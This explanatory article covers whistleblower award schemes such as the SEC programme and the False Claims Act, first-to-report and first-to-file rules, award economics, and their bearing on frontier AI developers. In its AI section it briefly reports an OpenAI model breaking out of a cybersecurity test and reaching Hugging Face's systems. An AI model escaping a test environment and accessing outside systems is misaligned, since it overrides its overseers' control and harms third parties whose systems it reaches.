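# Whistleblower rewards and the first-to-report rule: effects on internal reporting and use at AI developers

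## What whistleblower rewards are and why they are discussed for AI developers

Whistleblower rewards are payments that a public authority makes to people whose information helps it punish misconduct or recover money. Each payment, called an award, is usually a percentage of what the authority collects. Discussion centers on two American schemes. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the proceeds. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person can send information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, and receive a share of the sanction if the agency wins its case. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

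Both schemes favour whoever brings the information first, which gives people a reason to report early and perhaps also to skip their own company's compliance office. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees have complained publicly since 2024 that they cannot safely report the dangers they see.

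### Who counts as a whistleblower

In ordinary speech, a whistleblower is someone "who brings wrongdoing within an organization to light", a dictionary definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013). Legal definitions are narrower. For the SEC programme, U.S. Congress' *Section 922, Dodd-Frank Act* limits the term to individuals, alone or acting jointly, who give the SEC information about a securities violation in the manner the agency prescribes. This excludes an engineer who tells only her manager. It also excludes trade unions and campaign groups. When commenters asked the SEC to include them, the agency replied that "individual" means a natural person (SEC, 2011).

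Internal reporting means telling someone inside the company, such as a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. External reporting means telling a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislator. One person can do both, and the order matters a good deal. Telling a journalist is neither, and does not by itself earn an award.

### Protection and payment

Anti-retaliation protection forbids employers from punishing people for reporting and gives those who are punished a remedy. Under section 922, an employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower. If she sues and wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice the pay she lost, with interest, and her legal costs. The employer pays this money, which compensates her for a loss.

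A whistleblower can receive an award without having lost anything. Her information must lead to a successful SEC action with sanctions above $1 million, and the award is then 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects. The SEC pays it from a fund that it fills with money from sanctions.

Qualifying for protection against retaliation is much easier than qualifying for an award. A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that a violation may have occurred, which the SEC interprets as a sincere belief that a colleague in her position might share. If an accountant reports what looks like invented revenue and investigators find an innocent explanation, she will not receive an award, but she can sue if her employer fires her for the report. A retired accountant who reports a real fraud may receive millions of dollars, though she has no job left to protect.

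The choice between internal and external reporting also affects an employee's protection against retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of public companies who report a concern about fraud to a supervisor. Dodd-Frank provides a stronger remedy, which includes double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that remedy to people who had reported to the SEC, so employees who report only to their company have the weaker one.

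### The case for paying, and the main worry

The argument for awards starts from the fact that employees see a company's work directly, while regulators see it through filings and occasional inspections. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 111-176*, which explains the Dodd-Frank bill, relies on testimony from Harry Markopolos, a fraud examiner who had tried to alert the SEC to Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. He told senators that tips had exposed 54.1 percent of the frauds uncovered in public companies, while external auditors had exposed 4.1 percent.

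Those figures support the claim that insiders know about fraud, but not that money leads them to report it, because most of these people had no prospect of an award. The SEC's earlier award scheme covered only insider trading and paid five people a total of $159,537 between 1989 and early 2010. The figures also include only frauds that were discovered.

The argument for rewards also rests on the risk to a whistleblower's career. The committee wrote that a whistleblower often risks "career suicide", and it regarded the guaranteed minimum payment as the critical part of the programme. A person deciding whether to take that risk needs to know roughly what she will get, which would be hard to predict if the award were purely discretionary. Protection alone does not remove the risk, because a court can order one employer to take her back but cannot make the rest of the industry want to hire her.

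The opposing worry is that outside rewards will draw reports away from a company's own channels. Companies had spent the years since Sarbanes-Oxley building hotlines and compliance offices. A company that learns of a problem early can often stop it long before an agency would finish an investigation. If employees go straight to the SEC, the company may learn of the problem late or not at all, and its compliance office grows less effective because it is used less.

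The SEC received more than 240 comment letters on its draft rules, along with some 1,300 form letters, and the writers were sharply divided over whether to require whistleblowers to report internally. Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes both sides. Supporters of a requirement said that letting whistleblowers bypass internal systems would weaken compliance programmes. Opponents said that a requirement would deter many whistleblowers from reporting at all. The SEC decided against a requirement, partly because it doubted the quality of some companies' internal processes, and offered incentives instead. For instance, whistleblowers can receive a larger award for taking part in the internal system and a smaller one for obstructing it. Both sides were making predictions, since the new programme had not yet paid any awards.

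### From 1863 to 2010

Paying informers is far older than the SEC. The Congressional Research Service cites a law of 695 under which King Wihtred of Kent gave half the fine for working on the Sabbath to the person who informed. Later English statutes of this kind gave rise to professional informers, who found forgotten laws and blackmailed people by threatening to sue. They became so unpopular that Elizabeth I issued a proclamation in 1566 to protect them from mobs.

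The US Congress turned to whistleblower rewards during the Civil War, when, according to the Justice Department, contractors were selling the Union Army sick mules, faulty rifles and rancid provisions. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, a civilian who defrauded the government owed $2,000 plus double the damage. Anyone could sue in the government's name, and a successful plaintiff kept half of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit, from a Latin phrase for a person who sues for the king as well as for himself. Senator Howard, who sponsored the bill, mainly wanted to tempt conspirators to betray their accomplices, on the principle of "setting a rogue to catch a rogue".

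His design did not require the person who sued to bring the government anything new. By 1942 Attorney General Biddle was complaining that plaintiffs were copying their cases from the government's own indictments and files. He called the suits "parasitical" and asked Congress to abolish them. In 1943 Congress kept the suits but barred those based on information the government already had. It also lowered the plaintiff's share from half to at most 25 percent, or 10 percent if the government ran the case. Congress therefore added the requirement for new information to the Act to prevent copying, not to make insiders report quickly.

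In 1986, Congress reversed course and strengthened the law. Federal authorities were then investigating 45 of the 100 largest defence contractors, including nine of the top ten, for multiple fraud offences. Congress raised the maximum share to 30 percent and increased what offenders owe from double to triple the damage. In the same statute, it gave employees a right to sue over retaliation. The House committee reasoned that an employee may be the only person who can bring the fraud forward, and may keep quiet if she would lose her job for doing so.

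By the 25th anniversary of the 1986 changes, the Justice Department had counted more than $30 billion in recoveries under the Act. That total includes recoveries in cases the government began itself, and it doesn't show how much of the money would have come in without awards.

Dodd-Frank extended whistleblower rewards from fraud against the government to fraud against investors. Congress modelled the scheme on a programme it had created in 2006 for the Internal Revenue Service. Instead of going to court, as a False Claims Act plaintiff does, a Dodd-Frank whistleblower sends a tip to the agency, which decides whether to act on it. Payments vary from year to year. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reported that the SEC and its counterpart for derivatives markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had both increased their awards again after a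 poor 2025.

### What "first to report" means

Suppose a town offers a reward for information about who is dumping waste in its river, and two workers at the same factory know. One tells the factory manager on Monday and waits for him to act. The other calls the town hall on Wednesday. On Friday the first worker, having heard nothing, calls too. The town pays the Wednesday caller, because it already had the information by Friday. A first-to-report rule is any condition that pays or favours the person whose information reaches the authority first. The term covers a range of conditions and is not the name of any single statute. The SEC programme requires original information, meaning information from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis that the agency did not already have from another source. The False Claims Act blocks a second private suit on the same facts while the first is pending.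 People have long tried to exploit such rules. In English law the first informer's suit shut out all the others, and the eighteenth-century jurist Blackstone recorded that offenders used to get their own friends to sue first.

### Why AI developers come into it

Whistleblowing at AI companies became a public issue on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that the companies had a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. Broad confidentiality agreements also kept staff from disclosing it themselves, they wrote. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI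 employees. Eleven of the thirteen were from OpenAI, so the letter is better evidence about that company than about the industry, although three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested financial interests;
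- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential risk information after other routes have failed.

They did not ask for money, and they took a middle position in the long-running dispute over who should hear a concern first. They accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process before going public once one exists, but they wanted to keep the freedom to speak publicly until then.

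The AI case is unusual partly because few people can see the risk. Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped to build a model have the information and expertise to identify its dangers. Governments could learn more from compulsory audits or incident reports, but as of mid-2025 the United States mostly did not require them. Bullock and Arnold add that the SEC depends on tips even though securities trading is thoroughly regulated. The comparison is fair but limited, because a securities tip often points to a document that shows a false number, whereas a warning about a model may rest on a judgement that other experts would dispute.

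The other feature is that much of the dangerous conduct may be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal test shows that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under competitive pressure, the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a charge that would hold up in court. Until then, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law, and an employee who told the government about the release in confidence might have no remedy if she lost her job over it.

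A close parallel occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that nobody can be sure the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

Lawful dangers are harder to cover with awards than with protection. A legislature can protect reports of such dangers by widening a definition, as the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would do. Congress had still not passed it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). But an award is a share of a sanction, and lawful conduct brings no sanction. Employees can still have large sums at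 stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. At the SEC's rates, the agency would have to collect between $6.7 million and $20 million to pay an award of that size.

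## From tip to payment: conditions, amounts and delays

The SEC pays for a tip only after an investigation, a successful enforcement action, a claim for an award and two rounds of decisions on that claim. This usually takes years, and most people who claim an award do not get one.

### The steps in order

A whistleblower first sends her information to the SEC, for example through its online portal, and can stay anonymous if a lawyer represents her. Enforcement staff then decide whether to investigate, and many investigations end without a case. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without taking action, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). It brought 303 "standalone" actions that year, a count of new cases that excludes proceedings over late filings and follow-ups to earlier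 court decisions.

If the SEC wins or settles, an order or judgment sets the sanctions. Orders in the same action are added together to meet the $1 million threshold for an award, so two orders of $600,000 qualify even though neither would alone. The Office of the Whistleblower, which runs the programme, then posts a notice of the case on its website, and people who think their information contributed to the case can apply. They have to watch for the notice because applications have a deadline, which applies even when a government shutdown closes the rest of the agency, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*.

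Staff assess each claim and issue a preliminary determination recommending an award or a denial. The claimant can ask to see the record behind it and request reconsideration. The Commission, which heads the agency, then issues a final order. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 82 preliminary determinations in favour of awards and 114 against. Staff handled another 198 claims through a shorter procedure called preliminary summary disposition.

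A final order in the whistleblower's favour does not guarantee a payment. The $1 million test is based on what the offender is ordered to pay, but the award is a percentage of what the SEC collects. In a September 2025 order, the SEC approved a claim from a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to investigators, pointed them to witnesses and documents, and helped them draft subpoenas, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing by then.

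Whistleblowers can be paid well after the SEC orders an award. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid them $170 million from its Investor Protection Fund but awarded only about $60 million, so at least $110 million must have gone to awards from earlier years. This delay adds to the time the case itself takes. The SEC has said that fraud cases often need two years or more to show results (National Law Review, 2026), and nobody can claim an award until the case has ended in sanctions.

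### How the SEC sets the percentage

The range of 10 to 30 percent applies to all successful claimants in a case combined, so three whistleblowers would share at most 30 percent.

Under a rule in force since December 2020, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower will receive the maximum award, 30 percent of the money collected, if that would be no more than $5 million. This covers cases where it collects up to about $16.7 million. The presumption does not apply if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also set it aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help, or if a maximum award would go against the public interest or the aims of the programme.

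In larger cases, the SEC treats the significance of the information as critical when it sets an award. When it divides an award between people, it often looks at whose information mattered more and when each of them sent it. It also considers continuing help, such as explaining documents or identifying witnesses, and its own interest in the case. That interest is high when investors are still losing money, or when part of the conduct took place abroad and staff would have struggled to find evidence alone. Using the company's internal channels can also raise the whistleblower's share.

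The three factors that defeat the presumption can also lower an award in a larger case. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay, four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and none for interference with internal reporting. Where the presumption does not apply, the SEC is not allowed to choose a lower percentage because the resulting sum looks too large.

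The penalty for delay matters because a percentage award gives people a reason to wait. Suppose a fraud would lead to a $20 million recovery if an employee reported it today and $40 million if she reported it next year. At 30 percent she would earn $6 million now, but if she waited and the SEC cut her share to 20 percent for the delay, she would earn $8 million. That reduction would not make her report sooner, though the risk that a colleague reports first might.

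### From a $50 million sanction to the sum received

An accountant tells the SEC that her company has invented revenue, and several years later a court orders the company to pay $50 million. The company pays $40 million before its money runs out. Her award must be between $4 million and $12 million, which is 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected. Because the maximum exceeds $5 million, the SEC does not presume that she should receive it.

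Her information opened the investigation and she met the staff many times, but she had waited a year after learning of the fraud to report it. The Commission sets the award at 20 percent, or $8 million. It gives a quarter of this to a colleague who later supplied bank records, which leaves her with $6 million. If her lawyer takes a third of her share, she keeps $4 million before tax, or 8 percent of the sanction reported in the newspapers.

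The wait reduces its value further. If she is paid six years after her tip and could have earned 5 percent a year on the money, $4 million is worth about $3 million on the day she reports.

The amount collected is the least certain assumption in this example. An insolvent company, or an individual who has spent the proceeds, might pay only $2 million of the $50 million. At the same 20 percent, the two whistleblowers would then share $400,000.

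### Why most claims fail

In fiscal 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven of those who received a final decision succeeded. This rate is a poor guide to a well-informed insider's chances, because some of the claims were hopeless. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case, and it barred five people that year.

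The SEC gives four main grounds for denial:

- The whistleblower did not come forward voluntarily, because the SEC or another authority had already asked her about the matter.
- Her information was not original.
- It did not lead to the successful action, because it never reached the enforcement staff or they did not use it.
- She did not submit it to the SEC.

The third ground is the hardest for a whistleblower to anticipate. She may accurately report a real fraud and still receive nothing if investigators built the case from other evidence. She cannot see which documents they relied on, so she has little idea how strong her claim is until she applies.

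The fourth can disqualify people who tell somebody else first. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who tipped off a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but gave the same information to the SEC only once its investigation was well under way. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the SEC that he was not entitled to an award.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rejects claims on similar grounds. In November 2026 it awarded more than $11 million to 14 people over a single fraud and refused six others. *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that some of the six had failed to provide documents and others had offered nothing significant. Many people may share a large award, and an equal split of this one would have given each of the 14 about $800,000.

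The SEC refused all 24 whistleblower claims it decided between October and December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The outlet, which campaigns for whistleblowers, treated this as a bad sign, but by the end of the fiscal year the SEC had awarded more than twice as much as in the year before. A single quarter is therefore weak evidence of the programme's direction.

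### Tips, awards and sanctions since 2023

The figures below come from the SEC's reports and from law firms' summaries of them, mainly National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The adjusted figures leave out unusually large judgments or sums that offenders had already paid in other proceedings.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | People given awards | Sums awarded | Sanctions ordered |
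|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | at least 65 | about $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | over $255 million | $8.2 billion (about $3.6 billion adjusted) |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | over $60 million | $17.9 billion (about $2.7 billion adjusted) |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | over $158 million | $1.095 billion (about $860 million adjusted) |

The number of people for 2023 is a minimum, inferred from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), which describes the 65 people in 2026 as the most since 2023.

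The SEC's annual totals cannot be used to calculate a tipster's chance of receiving an award. In 2025 the SEC counted 48 award recipients and 27,000 tips, a ratio of less than 0.2 percent. But the people who received awards that year had sent their tips years earlier, and most of the cases that might result from the 2025 tips had not yet begun. The SEC also counts a person twice if she receives awards in two separate orders, and one person can send thousands of tips. Calculating the success rate would require following everyone who sent a tip in, say, 2018 and recording how many had received money by 2026.

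Average awards are also misleading. The 2026 total averages $2.4 million per person, but two awards made up more than two-fifths of that total. One, in April, exceeded $50 million and followed a tip about misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). *SEC Awards $20M To Securities Fraud Whistleblower* (Perera, 2026) reports that the other, in June, was about $20 million, for a tip about a securities manipulation scheme. By contrast, three people received about $570,000 in March.

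Lawyers who represent whistleblowers disagree about the recovery. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, says the SEC's report to Congress of 16 November 2026 gives few details, and thinks the agency has become stingier with awards but is still committed to the programme. Sean McKessy, the first head of the whistleblower office, who now works for a firm that brings such claims, was more hopeful and saw reason for "cautious optimism" in Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Part of the rise may be due to timing, because staff recommended 82 awards in fiscal 2025 and some of those probably became final only in 2026.

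### Falling sanctions and later awards

Because sanctions are now fewer and smaller, later awards should be smaller too. Two large judgments obscure the size of the fall in the headline totals. One, over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, accounts for $14.9 billion of the $17.9 billion ordered in 2025. The other, against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs and its founder, Do Kwon, accounts for about 56 percent of the 2024 total. The adjusted figures fell from about $3.6 billion in 2024 to $2.7 billion in 2025 and $860 million in 2026. For the 2026 figure, lawyers subtracted $235 million that, according to the SEC (2026), a court had deemed satisfied in a separate case.

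If whistleblowers had been behind every 2026 case and the SEC collected the whole $860 million, awards would total between $86 million and $258 million. The true sum will be lower, because tips contribute to only some cases and the SEC does not collect everything. A year like this could not produce awards equal to the $600 million of 2023, since even at 30 percent the SEC would have to collect $2 billion.

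The decline in enforcement will take time to affect awards. The 2026 awards are based on cases that ended earlier, when sanctions were higher, so the rise in awards that year does not show that the programme is unaffected by the decline.

The kind of case matters as well as the total. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in 2026, against 784 in 2023. According to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Legal 500, fewer than 7 percent of its new cases concerned public companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013. That is at most 16 cases. Employees of large listed companies, who can point to internal documents and a rich defendant, therefore have fewer cases to contribute to. Two-thirds of the new cases named at least one individual, and individuals will often have less money to collect than companies.

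The SEC's leaders say they are deliberately bringing fewer cases to concentrate on serious fraud. If they are right, some of the lost cases would have been of little use to whistleblowers. In 2024, for example, the SEC imposed more than $600 million in penalties on firms that had failed to keep employees' messages, and it has since called its pursuit of such cases a misuse of resources. The smaller caseload may also reflect a loss of staff. The enforcement division lost 18 percent of its staff after the change of administration in 2025, and National Law Review expects this to limit the number of cases in the near term.

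The fund held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, enough for about two years of awards at the 2026 level, and Congress provided ways to refill it, so a shortage is not an immediate danger. *Financial Audit* (2026), by GAO, the government's auditing office, reports that the SEC collected $4.8 billion in penalties in 2025, part of which goes to the fund. The limit on future awards is the amount collected in the cases that whistleblowers help to bring.

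### Serial tips and the load on the office

The SEC received 12,322 tips in 2022, and the annual number has since more than doubled, mostly because two people sent nearly 7,000 tips in 2023 and more than 14,000 in 2024. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) found that everyone else had sent roughly the same number each year, perhaps slightly fewer, and concluded that tips had probably peaked.

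The 2025 figures count against that conclusion. The same two people sent about 12,000 tips that year, while everyone else sent about 15,000. That is over a third more than the just under 11,000 that everyone else sent in 2024.

Artificial intelligence may be part of the reason. Whistleblower lawyers told Jarvis that it was causing a surge of tips, some of which could become "compelling" cases. They could have meant tips about what companies claim for their AI products, or tips written with an AI system's help. Tips about AI products would give investigators a new kind of misconduct to look for. AI-written tips would give them more to read and make it harder to tell quickly which senders know something, because an AI system can produce a fluent ten-page complaint in a minute.

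Reading tips takes considerable staff time. Spending half an hour on each of the 12,000 tips from the two serial senders would take the SEC 6,000 hours, or more than three people working full time for a year. The SEC also has to read more than whistleblower tips. Orrick (2026) gives a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds for 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before.

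The SEC can exclude people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, but this power does not solve the problem because it does not cover someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award. Charging a fee for each tip would discourage serial senders, but it would also discourage an employee who is unsure whether she has seen a crime. Automatic sorting is cheaper, but it could discard a tip that is unusual but true. Failing to read a good tip harms investors and deprives the whistleblower of her award, since the SEC pays only for information that its staff used.

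### How large an award has to be

An employee who cares only about money will report if the award she can expect exceeds what reporting will cost her. Let *C* be her personal cost, mainly lost income, and *p* the chance that her tip ends in an award. If *M* is the money collected and *s* her share of it, she reports when

*p* × *s* × *M* > *C*.

A whistleblower with a 10 percent chance of success, a potential recovery of $40 million and the maximum share of 30 percent has an expected award of $1.2 million. This is enough for a junior employee who would lose a year's salary, but not for a director who would never work in the industry again and stands to lose $5 million. The director would need a larger share, a larger recovery or a better chance of success.

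The chance of failure also raises the recovery that someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position would need. If a tip had a 10 percent chance of success, the SEC would have to collect about $67 million from a successful case at the top award rate, or $200 million at the bottom rate, for the expected award to match his nearly $2 million of equity.

This supports one common complaint about the SEC's recent awards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size* reports that the median award has been falling. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, objects that large awards are the key to attracting senior executives. The people with the most valuable knowledge often have the best-paid jobs, so they are likely to be the first to stop reporting when awards are small. Other people, however, report out of conscience and would do so for nothing,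 so raising the award only increases what the programme pays them.

Awards also have an upper limit. If an award were larger than the sanction, two people could profit by staging an offence. For example, a manager could break the rules and have a friend report him. If the manager paid a $10 million sanction and the friend collected $12 million, they could split the $2 million difference. With an award of 30 percent of the sanction, the friend would receive only $3 million and the pair would lose $7 million.

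In practice, false and careless reports set a tighter limit on awards. A higher award encourages honest reports, but it also encourages guesses and inventions that have some chance of succeeding. The best award is where the benefit of one more true report equals the harm from the weak reports that come with it. If AI systems make weak reports almost effortless to write, the best award becomes smaller, unless the agency also gets better at telling weak reports from true ones.

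Designers can strengthen the incentive without changing the percentage. Protection against retaliation lowers *C*, and an agency that investigates more of its good tips raises *p*. Paying sooner also helps. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the accountant's $4 million is worth about $3 million to her if it arrives after six years and $3.6 million after two.

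## Deciding who was first

An employee who reports a fraud may find that it has already come to light. A colleague may have reported it, investigators may already have the documents, a newspaper may have run the story, or her company may have reported itself in the hope of a smaller penalty. First-to-report rules differ in which of these disqualify her from an award, and in whether she can still qualify by providing better information.

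### Cartel leniency, a pure race

The strictest rule applies to companies rather than employees. When companies secretly agree on prices, the US Justice Department offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member of the cartel that confesses and helps to convict the others. Only one company per cartel can get immunity, but one that confesses a day later can still offer to cooperate in return for a lower fine.

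Cartels are hard to detect because everyone who knows about them profits from them. Offering immunity only to the first company to confess makes each member afraid that another will confess first. If the second company also received immunity, each member could safely wait to see whether anyone else confessed. The European Commission has a milder version, in which the first company pays no fine and later ones can have their fines cut by up to half if they bring evidence of significant value.

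A race to report first could push a company to confess before it knows what it has done. The Justice Department therefore lets a company's lawyer ask for a "marker", which holds the company's place in line for a limited time while it investigates. The False Claims Act has nothing similar for an employee who is still gathering evidence.

### How a qui tam suit runs

Under the U.S. Code, an employee who brings a qui tam suit files her complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret, even from the company. She also gives the government substantially all the important evidence she has. The Justice Department then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. It can ask the court for extensions if it has a good reason, and the law doesn't limit how many it can get or how long they last. If the department declines, she can continue alone for a larger share of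 any money recovered.

Even if a whistleblower files first, the government can settle the case over her objections or end it. Brook Jackson, who worked for a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, brought a qui tam suit that challenged the scientific integrity of the trials. The government at first declined to join, but later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026 in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Judge Willett, 2026).

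The seal lets the government investigate quietly, but it also hides the suit from others who might bring the same claim. An employee can spend months preparing a case without knowing that a colleague has already filed it.

### The first-to-file bar

While one private suit is pending, only the government may bring "a related action based on the facts underlying the pending action". The Congressional Research Service says the rule is meant to keep out copycat and piggyback suits.

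Judges treat two suits as related if the later complaint alleges the same material elements of fraud as the earlier one, even if some details differ. *Stein v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc.* (2024) shows how much this test can exclude. Several people had already sued the health company Kaiser for "upcoding", or recording diagnoses that patients' records did not support in order to be paid more. Marcia Stein and Rodolfo Bone then brought a suit explaining why Kaiser's diagnoses of three conditions, including sepsis and malnutrition, were unsupported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Stein and Bone could not continue because the earlier suits had already alerted the government to the essential facts of the scheme, and theirs only added detail about a few diagnoses.

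The judges' reasoning makes sense if the government can easily find the details once it knows about the scheme, but that is doubtful in a company with millions of patient records. An investigator can't tell from a general complaint about upcoding which records to open, but might have been able to from Stein and Bone's complaint.

The case also raised the question of which versions of the complaints to compare, because plaintiffs often amend them. Stein and Bone had added the third condition, a disease of the main artery, after they first sued. They wanted the court to compare the current versions of all the complaints rather than the versions that existed when they filed. The judges found that the suit failed either way and left the question open. Their ruling is not binding precedent, so it is a better guide to how judges apply the test than to what the law requires in every case.

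Two months earlier, a larger panel of the same court had decided that the bar does not limit a court's power to hear a case. That ruling, *Stein v. Kaiser Found. Health Plan, Inc* (2024), overturned the Ninth Circuit's own precedents on an issue that divides the federal appeals courts, though it did not change the final outcome for Stein and Bone. The difference matters mainly when a company's lawyers fail to raise the bar in time. A company can lose an ordinary defence that way, but judges must check their own power to hear a case even if nobody mentions it.

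### When the bar lifts

The leading case on how long the first-to-file bar lasts concerns a man named Carter, who worked for a defence contractor in Iraq in 2005. He alleged that Halliburton and its then subsidiary KBR had charged the government for water purification on military bases that they had not carried out. According to Courthouse News, courts dismissed three of his suits under the bar. The first failed because of an earlier suit by Todd Thorpe.

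The contractors asked the Supreme Court to hold that an earlier suit permanently blocks later ones. Their question to the justices, which appears in the Supreme Court's *Kellogg Brown & Root v. United States, ex rel. Carter* (2014), said the bar "creates a race to the courthouse". The justices rejected their argument 9–0. SCOTUSblog's case page, *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Carter*, summarises the holding that the bar keeps new claims out only while related claims are still pending. The justices relied on the ordinary meaning of "pending", since nobody would call a dismissed suit pending.

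This gives the second person another chance if the first one drops the case or handles it badly, but that chance may come too late. A plaintiff must generally sue within six years of the violation, according to Chanrobles' online copy of *Kellogg Brown & Root Servs., Inc. v. United States ex rel. Carter* (2015). Carter argued that a wartime law paused this time limit, but the justices rejected that argument. If the first suit settles, the government has usually given up its claim against the company, so the second person has nothing to sue for.

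*Kellogg Brown & Root*, an article published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, criticises the decision for defeating a major purpose of the bar and warns that contractors now have a "perverse incentive" to delay. The worry is plausible, because a contractor that drags out a weak first suit keeps stronger ones out of court, perhaps until the six years have passed. But the permanent bar that the contractors wanted would have been worse for the government. One careless plaintiff could have stopped everyone else from suing over the same fraud, and a company might even have arranged for a friend to file a suit designed to fail, as offenders did in Blackstone's day.

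### Old news and original sources

The False Claims Act also keeps the government from paying for information that has already been published, such as in a newspaper. A 1943 ban on suits based on information the government already had now applies only to suits against members of Congress, judges and senior officials. For other defendants, the main test is whether the information is public. A plaintiff can therefore sue over facts already in government files, unless the government has gone to court over them or begun proceedings for a civil penalty.

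Under the public disclosure bar, a judge must dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in one of three places:

- a federal hearing in a case to which the government is a party;
- a report, hearing, audit or investigation by Congress or a federal body;
- the news media.

The suit can proceed if the government objects to its dismissal or if the plaintiff shows that she is an "original source". She qualifies if she voluntarily gave the government her information before it became public, or if she has independent knowledge that materially adds to the public account and gave it to the government before suing.

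Suppose a newspaper reports that a clinic bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for patients it never treated. A nurse who has a list of those patients probably adds something material, but one who can only confirm the story probably does not. Better information can therefore get a late plaintiff past the public disclosure bar, but not past the first-to-file bar while a colleague's suit is pending. Even if her suit survives, the court can limit her to 10 percent of the proceeds or less if the case rests mainly on public information from other people.

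A company's private self-disclosure is not on the list. As the Act is worded, it does not by itself block an employee's suit, because it is not public. She may still get nothing if the government settles with the company before she files. If she files first and the government then pursues the company through another procedure, she keeps the rights she would have had in her own suit.

### The constitutional challenge in Zafirov

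All of this assumes that private people may sue on the government's behalf, which defendants have recently disputed. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had submitted false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed the case. She reasoned that a relator, the person who brings a qui tam suit, holds so much government power that the relator is an officer of the United States. The Constitution requires a formal appointment for officers, and nobody had appointed Dr Zafirov.

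No court had ruled this way before. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, defendants across the country copied the argument, but courts rejected it in every later case except one, which Mizelle also decided.

On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, set her ruling aside. Its opinion, *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (LAW.co, 2026), rests on the requirement that an officer hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case and brings at most a single payment, which depends on winning. The role is also personal to the relator, and here the judges cited the first-to-file bar, which prevents another private person from taking over the case.

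The defendants cited *Carter* against this argument. They said that if a second person can sue once the first suit has failed, there must be a permanent "office of relator" that different people can fill. The judges replied that *Carter* allows a new person to bring a new suit, but not to take over the old one.

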